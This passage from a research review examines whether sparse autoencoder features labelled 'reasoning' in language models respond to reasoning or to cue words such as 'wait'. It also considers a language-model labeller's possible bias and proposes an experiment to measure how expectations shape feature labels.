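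Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the simpler explanation that such features respond to words typical of reasoning. They first explain why an SAE might favour these words. Suppose every reasoning text adds a cue, such as "wait", to the activation with strength 3. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and has the same overall strength, but it is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.3 in each. An SAE with a penalty of λ = 2 gains nothing from encoding a direction with strength below 1. By their formula, it keeps the cue at strength 2 and recovers less than 0.1% of the squared length of the rest, even if the dictionary contains all the right directions. But the example assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no strong direction apart from the cue, which is part of what is in dispute.

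They chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then added to ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. This made 45 to 90% of the features noticeably more active, depending on the combination. For Galichin and colleagues' own SAE, the figures were 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other. These percentages include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Counting only large effects, the figures for that SAE were 46% and 25%.

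Gemini 3 Pro put the remaining features through a harder test. It guessed what each feature responds to, then wrote texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning was a counterexample to the reasoning label if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum, and a paraphrase was one if activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

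The result of 0 out of 248 shows that the label "reasoning" is too strong for these features, but the standard was very strict. Even the Arabic script feature misses a common prefix, so a thorough search for counterexamples might have disqualified it too. Gemini was told to find counterexamples and also made the final classification, so it may have been biased toward rejecting the label. Running the same procedure on features with well-established labels would show how often it rejects a good label.

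The test also doesn't settle the question for the original 46 features. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose features by a different rule, so the two sets may overlap only partly. They limit their conclusion to single features and acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features or mixed with cues inside a single feature. Their own amplification experiment adds little evidence, because amplifying two of the three features they tried lowered accuracy on a four-option science test below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the edit damaged the model.

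For now, "language of hesitation and checking in reasoning traces" is a safer label for features like these than "reasoning". It fits both the word tests and the changes in the model's output, because a model that writes "wait" more often may then check its work. Galichin later worked with Korznikov and colleagues on the study in which partly random SAEs nearly matched trained ones on label scores.

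### Measuring the motive itself

None of these studies measures a labeller's motive directly. They either remove an opportunity for motive to affect the label or show how easily a convenient label passes. The evidence table from Lamsiyah and colleagues grades how hard the tests of a label were, but it also leaves out what the labeller expected. The experiments that come closest to measuring motive are those on natural language autoencoders that learned to mention Carthage or to write falsehoods.

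A similar experiment on SAE labels would be simple. A language model would label 1,000 features four times from the same excerpts. Two runs would use the same neutral prompt, to measure how much labels vary between runs. The third prompt would add that the researchers hope to find signs of deception, and the fourth would add that the features come from a network with random weights. If the labels from the third and fourth runs differed from the neutral labels more than the neutral labels differed from each other, the excess would measure the effect of expectation. At the price of the GPT-4.1 labels mentioned earlier, all 4,000 labels would cost less than $40.
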